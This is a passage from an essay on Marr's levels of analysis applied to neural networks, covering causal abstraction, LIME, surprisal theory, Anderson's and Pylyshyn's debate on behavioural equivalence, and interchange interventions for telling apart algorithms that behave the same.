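After the third operation, the arithmetic is gone, and what remains is the circuit of three equality gates.

The same operations can produce higher-level models. If we drop B₁ and B₂, the output depends directly on the four input variables. If we then merge those variables into one with sixteen values, the model becomes a table that gives "yes" for eight values and "no" for the other eight. This is the input-output function, but the operations let us continue. We could merge the eight "yes" values into one and the eight "no" values into another, and the resulting model would only copy its input. To make the input-output function the highest level, we have to add the rule that different input values must remain distinct.

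Geiger and colleagues build a longer series of increasingly abstract models for bubble sort, a procedure for putting a list in order. It goes through the list left to right, swaps any two neighbors that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass changes nothing. Starting from 3, 2, 1, the first pass gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 2, 3. The most detailed model has variables for every comparison and for the number that each pass carries along the list. Dropping these leaves only the lists between passes. Merging variables then gives each position a single variable that holds its whole history, which for the first position is 2, 1, 1 and so on. At this stage the model contains loops, because the histories depend on one another. Merging values keeps only the number each history settles on, and the final model maps unsorted lists to sorted ones. They use the example to show how much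 the theory can express, and they don't use Marr's names for its stages.

### What the ordering adds to Marr

Marr gave no test for whether a child and a cash register both add by carrying. Ordering causal models by abstraction provides one. Both add by carrying if that procedure is an abstraction of a causal model of the child and of a causal model of the register. A register that adds by counting up fails the test, even though its totals are always right.

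The ordering also explains why the levels are loosely coupled, a claim Marr supported with examples. Each step upward discards information, so the higher model alone doesn't determine the lower one.

Causal abstraction fits the three levels themselves less well, starting at the bottom. To illustrate how one model can leave out details of another, Geiger and colleagues use computer hardware, which operates on bits of memory, and assembly code, the basic instructions the hardware carries out. The code is more abstract than the hardware but more concrete than any program written in a language such as Python. A neural network's arithmetic, such as its matrix multiplications, is also in between, since it implements whatever algorithm the network has learned and is itself implemented by a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put both the matrix multiplications and the chip at the implementational level.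 Causal abstraction separates them, and uses "implementation" for the relation of any lower model to a higher one rather than for a particular level.

The middle is crowded. The hand-built network has eight hidden units, and we can keep or drop each one independently. Dropping alone therefore produces 2⁸ = 256 models, including the original network and the model with no hidden variables. Merging variables and values adds others. Even the circuit of three equality gates, which is already quite abstract, has several models between it and the input-output function:

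| Model | Between input and output | Rule for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full circuit | B₁ and B₂ | C = [B₁ = B₂] |
| First pair only | B₁ | C = [B₁ = [A₃ = A₄]] |
| Second pair only | B₂ | C = [[A₁ = A₂] = B₂] |
| Answer only | D = [[A₁ = A₂] = [A₃ = A₄]] | C = D |
| Input-output function | nothing | C = [[A₁ = A₂] = [A₃ = A₄]] |

The model that keeps only B₁ and the model that keeps only B₂ are both abstractions of the full circuit, and the input-output function is an abstraction of both. But neither model is an abstraction of the other, because B₁ carries no information about whether the second pair matches, and B₂ carries none about the first. (This assumes that each input corresponds to itself. If the two pairs could be swapped, the models would differ only in name.) These models therefore can't all be placed in a single order from least to most abstract, as Marr's levels can.

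The answer-only model poses a different problem. We obtain it from the circuit by merging B₁ and B₂ into one variable, then reducing that variable to two values, one for when B₁ and B₂ are equal and one for when they differ. The model lies below the input-output function because it has an intermediate variable, but that variable already holds the answer, and the rest of the model only copies it. It explains how the network solves the puzzle no better than the table of sixteen answers does. A model can therefore lie strictly between the bottom and the top without describing an algorithm in any useful sense.

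### Degrees of detail or kinds of question

One response is that the ordering corrects Marr, who wrote as if there were a single algorithmic level. Programmers describe algorithms at many levels of detail. Bubble sort with every comparison written out is an algorithm, and so is a coarser version that specifies only what each pass does to the list. The number of levels was never entirely settled either, since Marr and Poggio began with four and Vilas and colleagues have returned to four. On this view, anyone who asks which algorithm a network runs has to say how much detail the answer should include. Models that can't be ranked by detail aren't a problem for this view, because they can both be accurate, as a building's wiring and plumbing plans can. The two one-pair models are related in a similar way, and the full circuit contains them both.

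The other response is that Marr's levels should not have been compared with an ordering by detail. Bechtel and Shagrir hold that each level answers a different question about a mechanism. The implementational level identifies the parts and what they do, the algorithmic level explains how the organization of the parts produces the result, and the computational level relates the task to the environment. One of their examples comes from cell biology, where gene networks often contain two components that inhibit each other. Models of this arrangement show that it can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and turns off only when the signal has become much weaker. This explanation doesn't depend on what the two components are made of. Which molecules are involved in a particular cell is a separate question, and a longer description of the switch would not answer it.

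Vilas and colleagues call levels of abstraction "orthogonal" to levels of explanation, meaning that one can vary either without changing the other. For example, researchers have explained how language models retrieve facts by describing what whole sub-modules do, without mentioning individual neurons. Vilas and colleagues treat this coarser description as a choice of detail within the implementational level. Similarly, if we drop the hand-built network's second hidden layer, the model has fewer variables but still describes numerical units and the weights between them. Adding a learning rate to the description of Adam makes it more detailed, but it still describes a procedure.

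The second response is the better interpretation of Marr. His contrast between afterimages and the Necker cube depends on what needs explaining, and we could not learn from any amount of detail about neurons that the cube's drawing has two equally plausible interpretations. The answer-only model also supports this response. The ordering allows that model as readily as the full circuit, so to reject it we have to appeal to what we wanted to know, which was how the network gets from the shapes to the answer.

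The ordering still matters at the algorithmic level. Bechtel and Shagrir themselves say that finding a pattern of organization requires abstracting from the details of a particular mechanism. A proposed algorithm that is not an abstraction of the network, even approximately or after a suitable translation, does not correctly describe how the network works. Causal abstraction therefore gives a condition that algorithmic-level answers must meet, but it doesn't determine which of the models that meet it are worth having. The first response is also right that Marr said little about how detailed such an answer should be.

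The step to the top of the ordering is also a change in kind. Geiger, Harding and Icard deliberately leave the notion of an algorithm open, with examples ranging from Turing machines to Python programs. But they exclude the theory of recursive functions, which characterizes the computable functions, because they regard it as a way to capture those functions and not as a model of computing them. By that standard, moving from the circuit to the table of sixteen answers removes the procedure as well as two variables. The table also contains no reason why a system should compute those answers, which Marr required of the computational level.

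## Whether an input-output description is a computational-level description

Causal abstraction represents behavior with the two-variable model introduced earlier, in which an input X causes an output Y. The mechanism of Y is the system's input-output function f:

Y = f(X).

Only interventions that set X are informative on this model, so it matches a network if and only if the two give the same output for every input.

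Some methods for explaining networks test nothing more. LIME, a popular method from 2016, explains a network's answer to one input by fitting a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the network on similar inputs. If L is the network, H the simpler model and Δ a set of inputs close to the original one, the fit is

LIME(H, L, Δ) = average over x in Δ of Distance(L(x), H(x)),

where lower values are better. Geiger and colleagues show that this is a special case of the scores for approximate abstraction. It gives equal probability to the interventions that set the input to a member of Δ, and zero probability to all others, including every intervention inside the network.

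A rule can score perfectly on some inputs to the hand-built network for the pairs puzzle and still be wrong for others. The network answers "yes" to (0, 0, 0, 0) and "no" to the four inputs that differ from it in one place. The rule "yes if every object is a 0" fits all five answers, but it is wrong for 7 of the 16 possible inputs, such as (1, 1, 0, 0). This rule fails if Δ contains all sixteen inputs, but any model that gives the right answers still scores perfectly, whatever its internal steps. If that model is a decision tree, a reader may mistake its steps for the network's own. LIME provides no evidence that they match, because it gives the same explanation for any two networks with identical behavior, a property its developers presented as an advantage.

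### The case for treating them as the same

It is tempting to place the two-variable model at Marr's computational level. The argument has three premises:

1. The computational level specifies what a system does and leaves the question of how to the levels below.
2. What an information-processing system does is turn inputs into outputs, so its input-output function is a complete statement of what it does.
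3. An algorithm determines an input-output function, and many algorithms share the same one. Marr's computational level is related to his algorithmic level in the same way.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) expand Marr's three levels into five as part of a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. They equate the first level, which they call behavioral, with Marr's computational level, and describe it as both the input-output mapping and the goal of the system. In their example, the goal is to sort a list of names, and bubble sort and merge sort are two ways to reach it. They define the levels by coarse-graining, which means treating states as the same when they are alike in some chosen respect. Grouping all implementations that run the same algorithm gives the algorithmic level, and grouping all algorithms that compute the same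 function gives the computational level.

The framework uses these levels to sort theories of consciousness by what they say consciousness depends on. Analytic behaviorists, who define mental states by behavior, belong at the top level because they hold that the algorithm makes no difference. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also places behavior at the computational level, but for a more practical purpose. It assigns to that level behavioral tests, in which researchers observe a model's predictions on constructed sentences. These tests require no access to a model's internals, so researchers can use them to compare models with different architectures.

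### What the reason adds

The argument leaves out Marr's requirement to explain why the system should compute this function. Philosophers disagree about how much that requirement matters. Bechtel and Shagrir report that Frances Egan, in 2010, associated the computational level with a formal theory that mainly specifies the mathematical function. They instead defend the interpretation, which Shagrir also set out in 2010, that a computational-level theory must connect the function to the system's physical environment.

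Their example is a brainstem network that helps control eye movements in cats, monkeys and goldfish. It converts signals that encode the eye's velocity into signals that encode its position by integrating, or adding up, velocity over time. An eye that moves at 10 degrees per second for a fifth of a second ends up 2 degrees from where it started. A real eye's position is related to its velocity by the same integral, so the network's calculation mirrors a relation in the world. This explains why the network should integrate its inputs rather than, say, factorize them, which would send the eyes to the wrong place. A table of the network's inputs and outputs would lack this explanation because it wouldn't show that the numbers stand for the movements of an eye.

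The pairs puzzle shows that the same function can be computed for two different reasons. When every object is a 0 or a 1, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. Engineers use this function to detect errors in transmitted data. The sender adds a fourth bit to every three so that the number of 1s is even, and an odd number at the receiver means that an error occurred in transmission. The hand-built network could do the receiver's job without any change to its weights. For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), "no" would be the right answer in both jobs, but in the puzzle the reason is that one pair matches and the other doesn't, while in the receiver it is that a bit has flipped.

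If the computational level includes the reason a system computes its function, the algorithm does not determine the whole level. Chandaria and colleagues' claim that fixing the algorithm fixes the computational level then holds only for the function. Someone who prefers Egan's reading could welcome this, since a description of a machine arguably shouldn't change when its owner finds a new use for it. Identifying the computational level with the input-output function also does little harm in a framework about consciousness, because the behaviorist theories at that level concern only behavior. But it moves the environment to a different level. Chandaria and colleagues treat the coupling between an organism and its environment as part of what Marr called implementation, whereas Bechtel and Shagrir find the environment's main role at the computational level.

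Knowing why a system computes a function also helps researchers find out what the function is. Bayesian psychologists, who model the mind as updating its beliefs by the rules of probability, have made this point with a pocket calculator whose symbols we barely understand. We are more likely to work out its algorithm if we first realize that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir ask how we would realize that. They answer that Marr relied on cues from the environment, but was too optimistic about how often these are apparent.

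Such cues matter more for a language model than for a calculator. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token inputs. Nobody can list its full input-output function, and behavioral tests cover only a tiny sample of it. One can always write Y = f(X), but for a large network the only complete statement of f may be the network itself.

Causal abstraction can include some of the environment. Geiger and colleagues describe the CEBaB benchmark, in which networks predict star ratings from restaurant reviews, and put the restaurant and the network in a single causal model. Food quality, service, ambiance and noise influence the review, which influences the network. If we drop every variable except food quality and the predicted rating, the remaining model describes how the quality of a real meal affects the network's output. This connects the network's behavior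 to the world outside it, as Bechtel and Shagrir require. The model would not show whether food ought to affect the rating as much as it does, since that depends on what the ratings are for.

### A network that makes mistakes

Suppose a network adds every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 correctly, except that it answers 52 to 37 + 25. We could say that it computes addition with one mistake, or that it flawlessly computes another function, g, which equals addition except that g(37, 25) = 52. Both descriptions agree with all 10,000 answers. As a causal model, g matches the network exactly, while addition is off by 10 for one pair in 10,000, an average error of 0.001. If accuracy were the only standard, we would have to choose g, and no network could ever make a mistake, because every network computes its own input-output function perfectly.

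The function g is wrong for a cash register because it breaks one of Marr's rules for a fair bill, that the order of the items should not change the total. A register that computed g would charge 52 for an item that costs 37 followed by one that costs 25, but 62 if the cashier rang them up in the opposite order.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar problem with a network's internal states. For a state to represent a property, they require that it carry information about the property, that the system use that information for its task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. They then imagine a network that almost implements the circuit of three equality gates. For one pair of differing objects, the network enters the state that normally goes with a matching pair and gives the wrong answer. The natural explanation is that the network misrepresents the pair as matching.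 But we can construct a second circuit whose variable for that pair has the same exception built in. The second circuit fits the network exactly, so by their definition the network implements that circuit and, strictly speaking, not the simple one. The variable in the second circuit takes the value that its rule prescribes, so under this description the network has not misrepresented the pair.

We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two grounds for this preference. A larger system around the network may treat its answer as an error and tend to correct it, which makes the simple circuit an ideal that the larger system pulls the network toward. Simpler algorithms may also better predict what a system will do next. The theory allows approximate abstraction, but they note that it leaves open an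 old question in the philosophy of science about when an approximation explains more than an accurate account does.

Simplicity can't be the whole answer. A register that never carries from the units column also answers 52 to 37 + 25, and it is wrong whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is 45% of the time. A simple rule describes it perfectly: add each column separately and keep only the last digit of the units sum. This rule satisfies all four of Marr's conditions for a fair bill, provided that refunds also ignore borrowing. It fails only the further condition that a more expensive item must raise the bill, because 37 + 2 comes to 39 and 37 + 3 comes to 30. The simplest accurate description of this register is therefore not addition, yet any shopkeeper would call the register broken. On the other ground, correction by a larger system, the register does count as broken, because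 customers and cashiers would complain. The training program corrects a network's errors in a similar way, but only until training ends.

Which function belongs at Marr's computational level is less clear when a system errs. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr's theories are meant to describe the function that a system really computes, even if they idealize it. Bayesian models are meant to describe the function that the system should compute, on the assumption that the system comes close. For a network that makes a single error, both approaches can give addition as the function. For the register that never carries, they give different functions, and an adequate account needs to state both because the difference between them makes the register faulty.

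### What a language model is for

A shopkeeper can say what a cash register is for, but one could derive a language model's purpose from at least three sources: its training objective, the task its user sets, and the data it learned from.

The training objective gives the most exact answer. For next-token prediction, the usual loss for a token w in a context c is −log q(w | c), where q is the probability the model assigned to that token. If w follows c in the training text with frequency p(w | c), the average loss in that context is

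−Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c), summed over all tokens w,

and it is lowest when q equals p. This yields both halves of a computational-level theory. The function is the distribution of next tokens in the training text, and the reason for computing it is that no other distribution has a lower loss.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used the training objective this way in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system shaped by next-word prediction should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They found, for example, that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher far more often when the message was a probable sentence than when it was an improbable one. We would have no reason to expect this difference if the model's only purpose were to decode ciphers.

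A model can meet its training objective and still fail at the user's task. Suppose a question about a popular myth appears many times in the training text, followed by a false answer 70% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.7, so a model that minimizes the loss will usually be wrong by the standard of someone who wants the truth. Developers also go on to train chatbots for other goals, such as answers that people rate highly, so next-token prediction is not the only objective used to train the finished product.

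Neither of these standards depends on facts about language. The same loss would suit a network that predicts the next note in a melody. We have to look at the data to find a reason as specific as the one Bechtel and Shagrir found for eye movements. An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". This is why a good predictor of English should track whether the subject is singular or plural. But this reason applies only to a system that has to predict or produce verbs, so the data can't replace the objective or the task.

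The purpose researchers assign to a system affects which algorithms they look for. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this with two views of human language. Noam Chomsky argued that its purpose is to structure thought, which suggests that a language system builds symbolic representations such as syntax trees. Others, including Michael Tomasello, hold that its purpose is to communicate, which draws attention to context and to what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Some behavior may have no such purpose. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that advocates of neural networks as models of the mind have said this about many aspects of human behavior.

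Marr's computational level includes the reason a system computes the function it does. For a model trained only to predict text, the best candidate for that reason is the training objective together with the data, because they account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. But they identify the function that training favors, and a particular network may fall well short of it. For example, a small model and a large one trained on the same data with the same objective can give different answers.

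### Surprisal and human-like output

Researchers who study human reading have had a similar dispute. John Hale proposed surprisal theory in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. According to the theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal in context, −log₂ p(w | c). A word with a probability of 1/64, for example, has a surprisal of 6 bits. Researchers now usually take the probabilities from language models and test how well the resulting surprisals predict reading times. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) classes the theory as computational-level because it characterizes the goal of sentence processing without specifying representations or algorithms. The paper adds that the theory may contain hidden algorithmic assumptions. Hale, for instance, thought his version assumed that readers consider every possible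 structure of a sentence in parallel.

Hale also gave a reason why improbable words should be hard to process. Given a grammar that assigns probabilities to possible sentence structures, a word's surprisal measures how much of the total probability the word rules out. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". If the structures that allow "fell" as the next word have a combined probability of 1/64, "fell" rules out all the others, and its surprisal is 6 bits.

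Without such a reason, the theory may have no content. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes this criticism and extends it to any theory that defines difficulty purely as a function of a language model's probabilities. For example, suppose three words in a text slow a reader down by 20, 40 and 60 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds per bit, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 fit these delays perfectly. We could find probabilities to fit any other delays in the same way, so a researcher who can choose them freely can't be wrong. The paper considers, but does not accept, the defense that the source of the probabilities is an algorithmic detail irrelevant to a computational-level theory.

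In practice, the probabilities come from models trained on text, which limits the choice. But Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that researchers try dozens or even hundreds of models and treat them as interchangeable. They compared three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, on 3,085 sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, while the highest correlation between any model and the human answers was about 0.45. They also converted the activations at each layer into word predictions. In Pythia, the probability of likely completions rose gradually from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 and RoBERTa it changed sharply at the end. In a second experiment, RoBERTa's top predictions were mostly words in the early layers, fragments and punctuation in the middle layers, and words again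 in later ones.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that surprisal from language models is neither a good computational-level theory nor a good algorithmic-level one. The differences between layers don't show that it fails at the computational level, because Marr expected different algorithms to compute the same function, as they acknowledge. Their better argument is that a computational-level theory should let us work out the properties of the function, which is hard to do with an opaque network.

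They also point to the Natural Stories Corpus, a widely used set of reading times. Surprisal had seemed to predict these times, but in 2025 the corpus's maintainers announced that the times had been off by one word. If a measure of the effort at each word fits data from the neighboring word, the fit is weak evidence for any account of why a word is hard.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to 25 commentators on their article arguing that linguists can learn from language models. Several commentators used Marr's levels to object that a match with human behavior at the computational level doesn't justify conclusions about the levels below. Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and asked why their brains should work like ours. He also noted that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields,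 while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from sharks, including how a different mechanism can achieve a similar goal.

Both sides of this exchange describe similar behavior as a similarity at the computational level, but Resnik's own examples show why that is hasty. Sharks and dolphins have the same goal but compute different functions, because sharks' inputs are electric fields and dolphins' are sounds. The aliens might produce the same sentences as people, but they would have learned to continue texts, while people mostly talk to tell each other things. Human-like output is evidence that a model and a person compute similar functions, at least for the sentences that researchers have tried. Showing that they compute them for the same reason would require evidence about each one's goal or what it was shaped to do.

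## Whether behavior can settle which algorithm is running

A model and a person may still use different procedures. There are two gaps between observed behavior and the algorithm that produced it.

One gap is between the answers a researcher has checked and the complete input-output function. If the adding network gets only 37 + 25 wrong, a researcher who tests 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs at random has a 90% chance of missing the error. More testing narrows this gap, and for a task this small, a researcher can close it by testing every pair.

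The other gap remains even when the whole function is known. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, both put any list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each one back past any larger items before it. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the items at their fronts. Because their outputs match for every list, no record of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

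### Anderson's mimicry argument

This second problem arose in the 1970s, when psychologists disagreed about mental images. Some held that a person who imagines a scene uses a representation much like a picture, and others that the mind encodes the scene as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone could not show which side was right.

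Anderson started from the point that a theory of representation makes predictions only when it also specifies the processes that use the representation. He distinguished three processes: E encodes a stimulus S into an internal representation, T transforms one internal representation into another, and D decodes an internal representation into a response.

Now suppose that a rival theory uses different representations. Let f be a function that recodes each of the first theory's representations as one of the rival's, without giving any two the same code, and let f⁻¹ be the function that recodes them back. If both functions are computable, the rival can copy the first theory by using these processes, where J is any of the rival's representations:

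E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J)).

T\* converts J into the first theory's form, does what that theory would have done, and converts the result back. With one transformation, the rival's response to S is

D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S))),

because f⁻¹ undoes f each time. The same cancellation works for any number of transformations. The rival does have to preserve every distinction that the first theory makes among stimuli. A representation that recorded only colors could not mimic one that recorded shapes. Anderson thought that pictures and propositions met this condition, since propositions can express all the information in a picture.

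Anderson applied the argument to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, which seemed to show that they were rotating a mental picture. In his picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, rotates the grid by a small angle at each step, and compares the upright result with a stored letter. In his propositional theory, the mind holds a list of the lengths and angles of the letter's line segments, along with the letter's orientation. Each step changes only the orientation, by the same small angle. If a step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes six steps in either theory, and one tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve. The two theories therefore predict the same answers and the same pattern of times.

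The general construction matches the first theory's times only if T\*, which consists of T and two conversions, takes no longer in the rival theory than T alone takes in the first. Anderson assumed that the rival's operations could be fast enough. He added that there is usually a simpler way to carry out T\*, as with the letters, where the propositional theory never has to construct a grid.

In the terms of causal abstraction, f is in effect a translation, and the rival is the first theory rewritten in new variables. The two theories go through corresponding states in the same order. Anderson noted that some people feel the distinction between such theories is almost meaningless, and he agreed. His construction shows that behavior can't settle which representation a system uses. It doesn't cover algorithms that take different steps, such as insertion sort and merge sort, whose running times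 might still distinguish them.

Anderson did not conclude that theories of the mind were untestable, since most models make different predictions from one another, and evidence against one model also counts against every model that mimics it. He thought that criteria such as parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice further. Directly observing whether the brain operates on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the matter, but he considered such evidence unlikely.

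### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1979) objected that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions he drew from it. Zenon Pylyshyn, a prominent critic of picture theories, also disagreed with Anderson, although he accepted that mimicry was possible. In a paper on mental rotation, Pylyshyn (1979) wrote that one could easily devise a propositional model with the same reaction times.

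Pylyshyn published his reply to Anderson in 1979 and restated it in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*. He pointed out that in every science, many theories can fit the finite set of observations. Someone could devise laws of physics that agree with everything observed so far and also imply that the earth is flat. Physicists don't conclude that the earth's shape is indeterminate, because they want general laws that won't need revision after each new observation. This is a good answer to the problem of finite samples, but it doesn't answer Anderson, because his mimics would agree with the original theory on all possible behavior.

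Pylyshyn replied more specifically that some of a system's behavior is evidence of how it produces the rest. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output function ("behaviorally equivalent" here), and strongly equivalent if they also compute it by the same procedure. For instance, a theory of arithmetic has to produce a person's answers, while the time the person takes is evidence of the steps used to reach them. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, imagines two theories that predict the same response times, one from an equation and the other from the number of operations performed. He is right that psychologists would prefer the second. But Anderson's propositional theory also derives its times from the number of steps, so this preference doesn't count against it.

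The main issue is what counts as a single step. If a theorist can treat any operation as basic, T\* counts as one step, however complicated it is. Pylyshyn therefore required theories to use only the operations in a system's functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations and resources it has for running procedures. A theorist who needs T\* as a basic operation would have to give independent evidence that the mind has it. Pylyshyn had no rule guaranteed to find the right architecture, but he proposed several kinds of evidence for identifying it.

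Relative timing is the main behavioral evidence of which algorithm is running. Insertion sort makes 1,023 comparisons on a list of 1,024 items that is already in order, and 523,776 on the same list in reverse order. Merge sort makes 5,120 in both cases. A faster computer would shorten every run, but insertion sort would still take far longer on the reversed list and merge sort would not. Pylyshyn called two procedures complexity equivalent if the resources they use vary with the input in the same way. He regarded this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, which requires the procedures to carry out the same algorithm.

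Timing is evidence about an algorithm only if time reflects the number of steps, and it may not. A computer can be slow because a disk's arm has further to travel. A person asked to imagine an event may reproduce the time they think the real event would take. Even when the assumption holds, more than one process can fit the data. Dawson (2022), in *Cognitive Architectures*, gives the example of Saul Sternberg's experiments, in which people memorized a short list and then judged whether a test item was on it. Their response times rose linearly with the list's length. Comparing the test item with each list item in turn would produce this result, but so could comparing it with all of them at once, if each comparison slows down as the list grows.

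Errors can also provide evidence. Researchers who studied children's subtraction in the late 1970s found that apparently careless mistakes followed detailed rules. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get 35 for 62 − 37 instead of 25, and 65 for 84 − 29 instead of 55. Because this rule predicts the exact wrong answer to new problems, the child is probably working column by column.

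Pylyshyn's other test was whether an operation changes with a person's beliefs or goals. A basic operation may change with illness or long practice, but it should not change merely because the person learns something new. Suppose people take longer to shift their attention across a larger distance in a mental image. If they do so because they believe that looking farther across a real scene takes longer, changing that belief should change the times. The original delay would then be evidence of what they knew about looking, but little evidence of the image's format. Pylyshyn argued that many imagery experiments had failed to rule out this explanation.

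### What carries over to networks

Reaction time has no useful counterpart in a single pass through a transformer, because every input goes through the same stack of layers. A hard problem takes no more successive steps than an easy one, so a network that sorted by insertion would take no longer on a reversed list than on a sorted list of the same length. Longer inputs require more arithmetic, but that is true whichever algorithm the network has learned.

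Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, offer a partial substitute. They run one pass per token, and the number of tokens can vary with the difficulty of the problem. The text also resembles the reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people thinking aloud as they solved problems. But Pylyshyn warned that people leave out steps and sometimes invent a rationale afterwards, and similar caution applies to models because training shapes the text they generate. A model might write more about problems that look hard because its training rewarded long answers to them, regardless of the computation inside each pass.

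The fixed number of layers rules out some algorithms. Chater and Oaksford discuss a similar limit on the brain, the hundred-step constraint, according to which a fast mental process can involve only about a hundred successive steps. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, so they can't be doing it by counting up one at a time. For a network, we know the limit exactly. If a model with 40 layers gives the sum of 3,700 and 2,500 in a single pass, it can't be counting up by one in each layer. Memory limits rule out other algorithms. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, too many for any existing model to store a separate answer for each, so a network that reliably adds random pairs of this size can't just be looking up the answers.

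A network's errors and its answers to unusual inputs are easy to collect, but they are part of its input-output function, so they can distinguish only algorithms that compute different functions. To choose between algorithms that compute the same function, we need further assumptions. A network that made the children's subtraction errors would probably be working column by column, although it could have memorized each wrong answer.

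In grammar, an unusual input can settle which of two rules a network has learned. Suppose a network learns to turn "The dog has eaten" into "Has the dog eaten?" It could move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question here, but not for "The dog that can swim has eaten". The main-clause rule correctly gives "Has the dog that can swim eaten?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" As Futrell and Mahowald report, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks, an older design that reads words in sequence, learned the first-auxiliary rule. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the main-clause rule.

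Internal evidence partly supports inferring a procedure from these questions. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments that found representations of sentence structure inside language models. But when Ahuja and colleagues pruned their own models by removing some of the connections, they found some parts that followed the structural rule and others that followed word order. The models' answers had shown which rule prevailed, but not that a competing rule was also present. Pruning alters a network, so it does not show exactly how the intact network worked. Still, saying only that "the model uses the structural rule" would leave out part of what it had learned.

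Researchers have also used errors to infer whether models have a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model should answer that the person expects chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often still answered as if the label had misled the person. Ullman took such failures as a sign that the model probably lacked a theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues, which found that models often failed to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag, and that this explained many of the errors. Many of them disappeared when the prompt stated explicitly that the person could see inside.

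The experiment resembles Pylyshyn's test for beliefs. An error that one extra sentence can correct is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the system. Pi and colleagues concluded that the failures came mainly from the models' knowledge of the world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. That is plausible, but a model that matched stories to familiar examples might also improve, because the added sentence makes the story less like the usual one about a misled person. Further prompts could test particular versions of the matching explanation, but they couldn't distinguish a model that represents the person's belief from one that matches its answers on every prompt without representing that belief.

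Behavior constrains which algorithm a network could be running, given assumptions about the network's resources and basic operations, but does not determine it. A network that adds ten-digit numbers correctly in one pass might carry from right to left, one column per layer, or it might work out all the carries together, by checking which columns add up to 10 or more and which add up to 9 and would pass on a carry from the right. If a layer can handle only one column's carry at a time, a network with four layers has too few steps for the first procedure. With 40 layers, both procedures are possible, and both give the right total for every pair of numbers, so the totals can't distinguish them. An experiment inside the network could separate the two, because changing one carry can affect later carries only if the network computes them from it.

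## Interchange interventions: telling apart algorithms with the same behavior

An interchange intervention combines parts of two ordinary runs of a network. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activations of chosen units. The experimenter then runs it on a base input, replaces those units' activations with the recorded ones, and lets the rest of the network continue. The proposed algorithm also runs on the base input, with one of its variables set to the value it takes on the source input. If the chosen units hold that variable, the network and the algorithm should give the same output.

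Researchers also call this activation patching, although some use that name for other changes to activations, such as setting them to zero or adding noise. Geiger and colleagues note that an interchange intervention sets units only to values that actual inputs produce in them. It therefore stays within the range where an alignment map has to work.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these experiments in which the two outputs match. With n possible inputs and one source at a time,

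accuracy = (1/n²) Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap].

The sum covers every choice of base and source, and each match counts as 1. An experiment that changes two variables can take each from a different source, so there are n³ combinations. For the pairs puzzle with three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample of the combinations.

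If the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces activations with identical ones and changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues point out that the score then reduces to ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Behaviorally equivalent algorithms always get the same score on these swaps, so only swaps between different inputs can tell them apart.

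### Finding the larger of two numbers

A small network from *Causal Abstraction* outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden units and an output Z:

N₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

N₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

N₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Z = ½(N₁ + N₂ + N₃).

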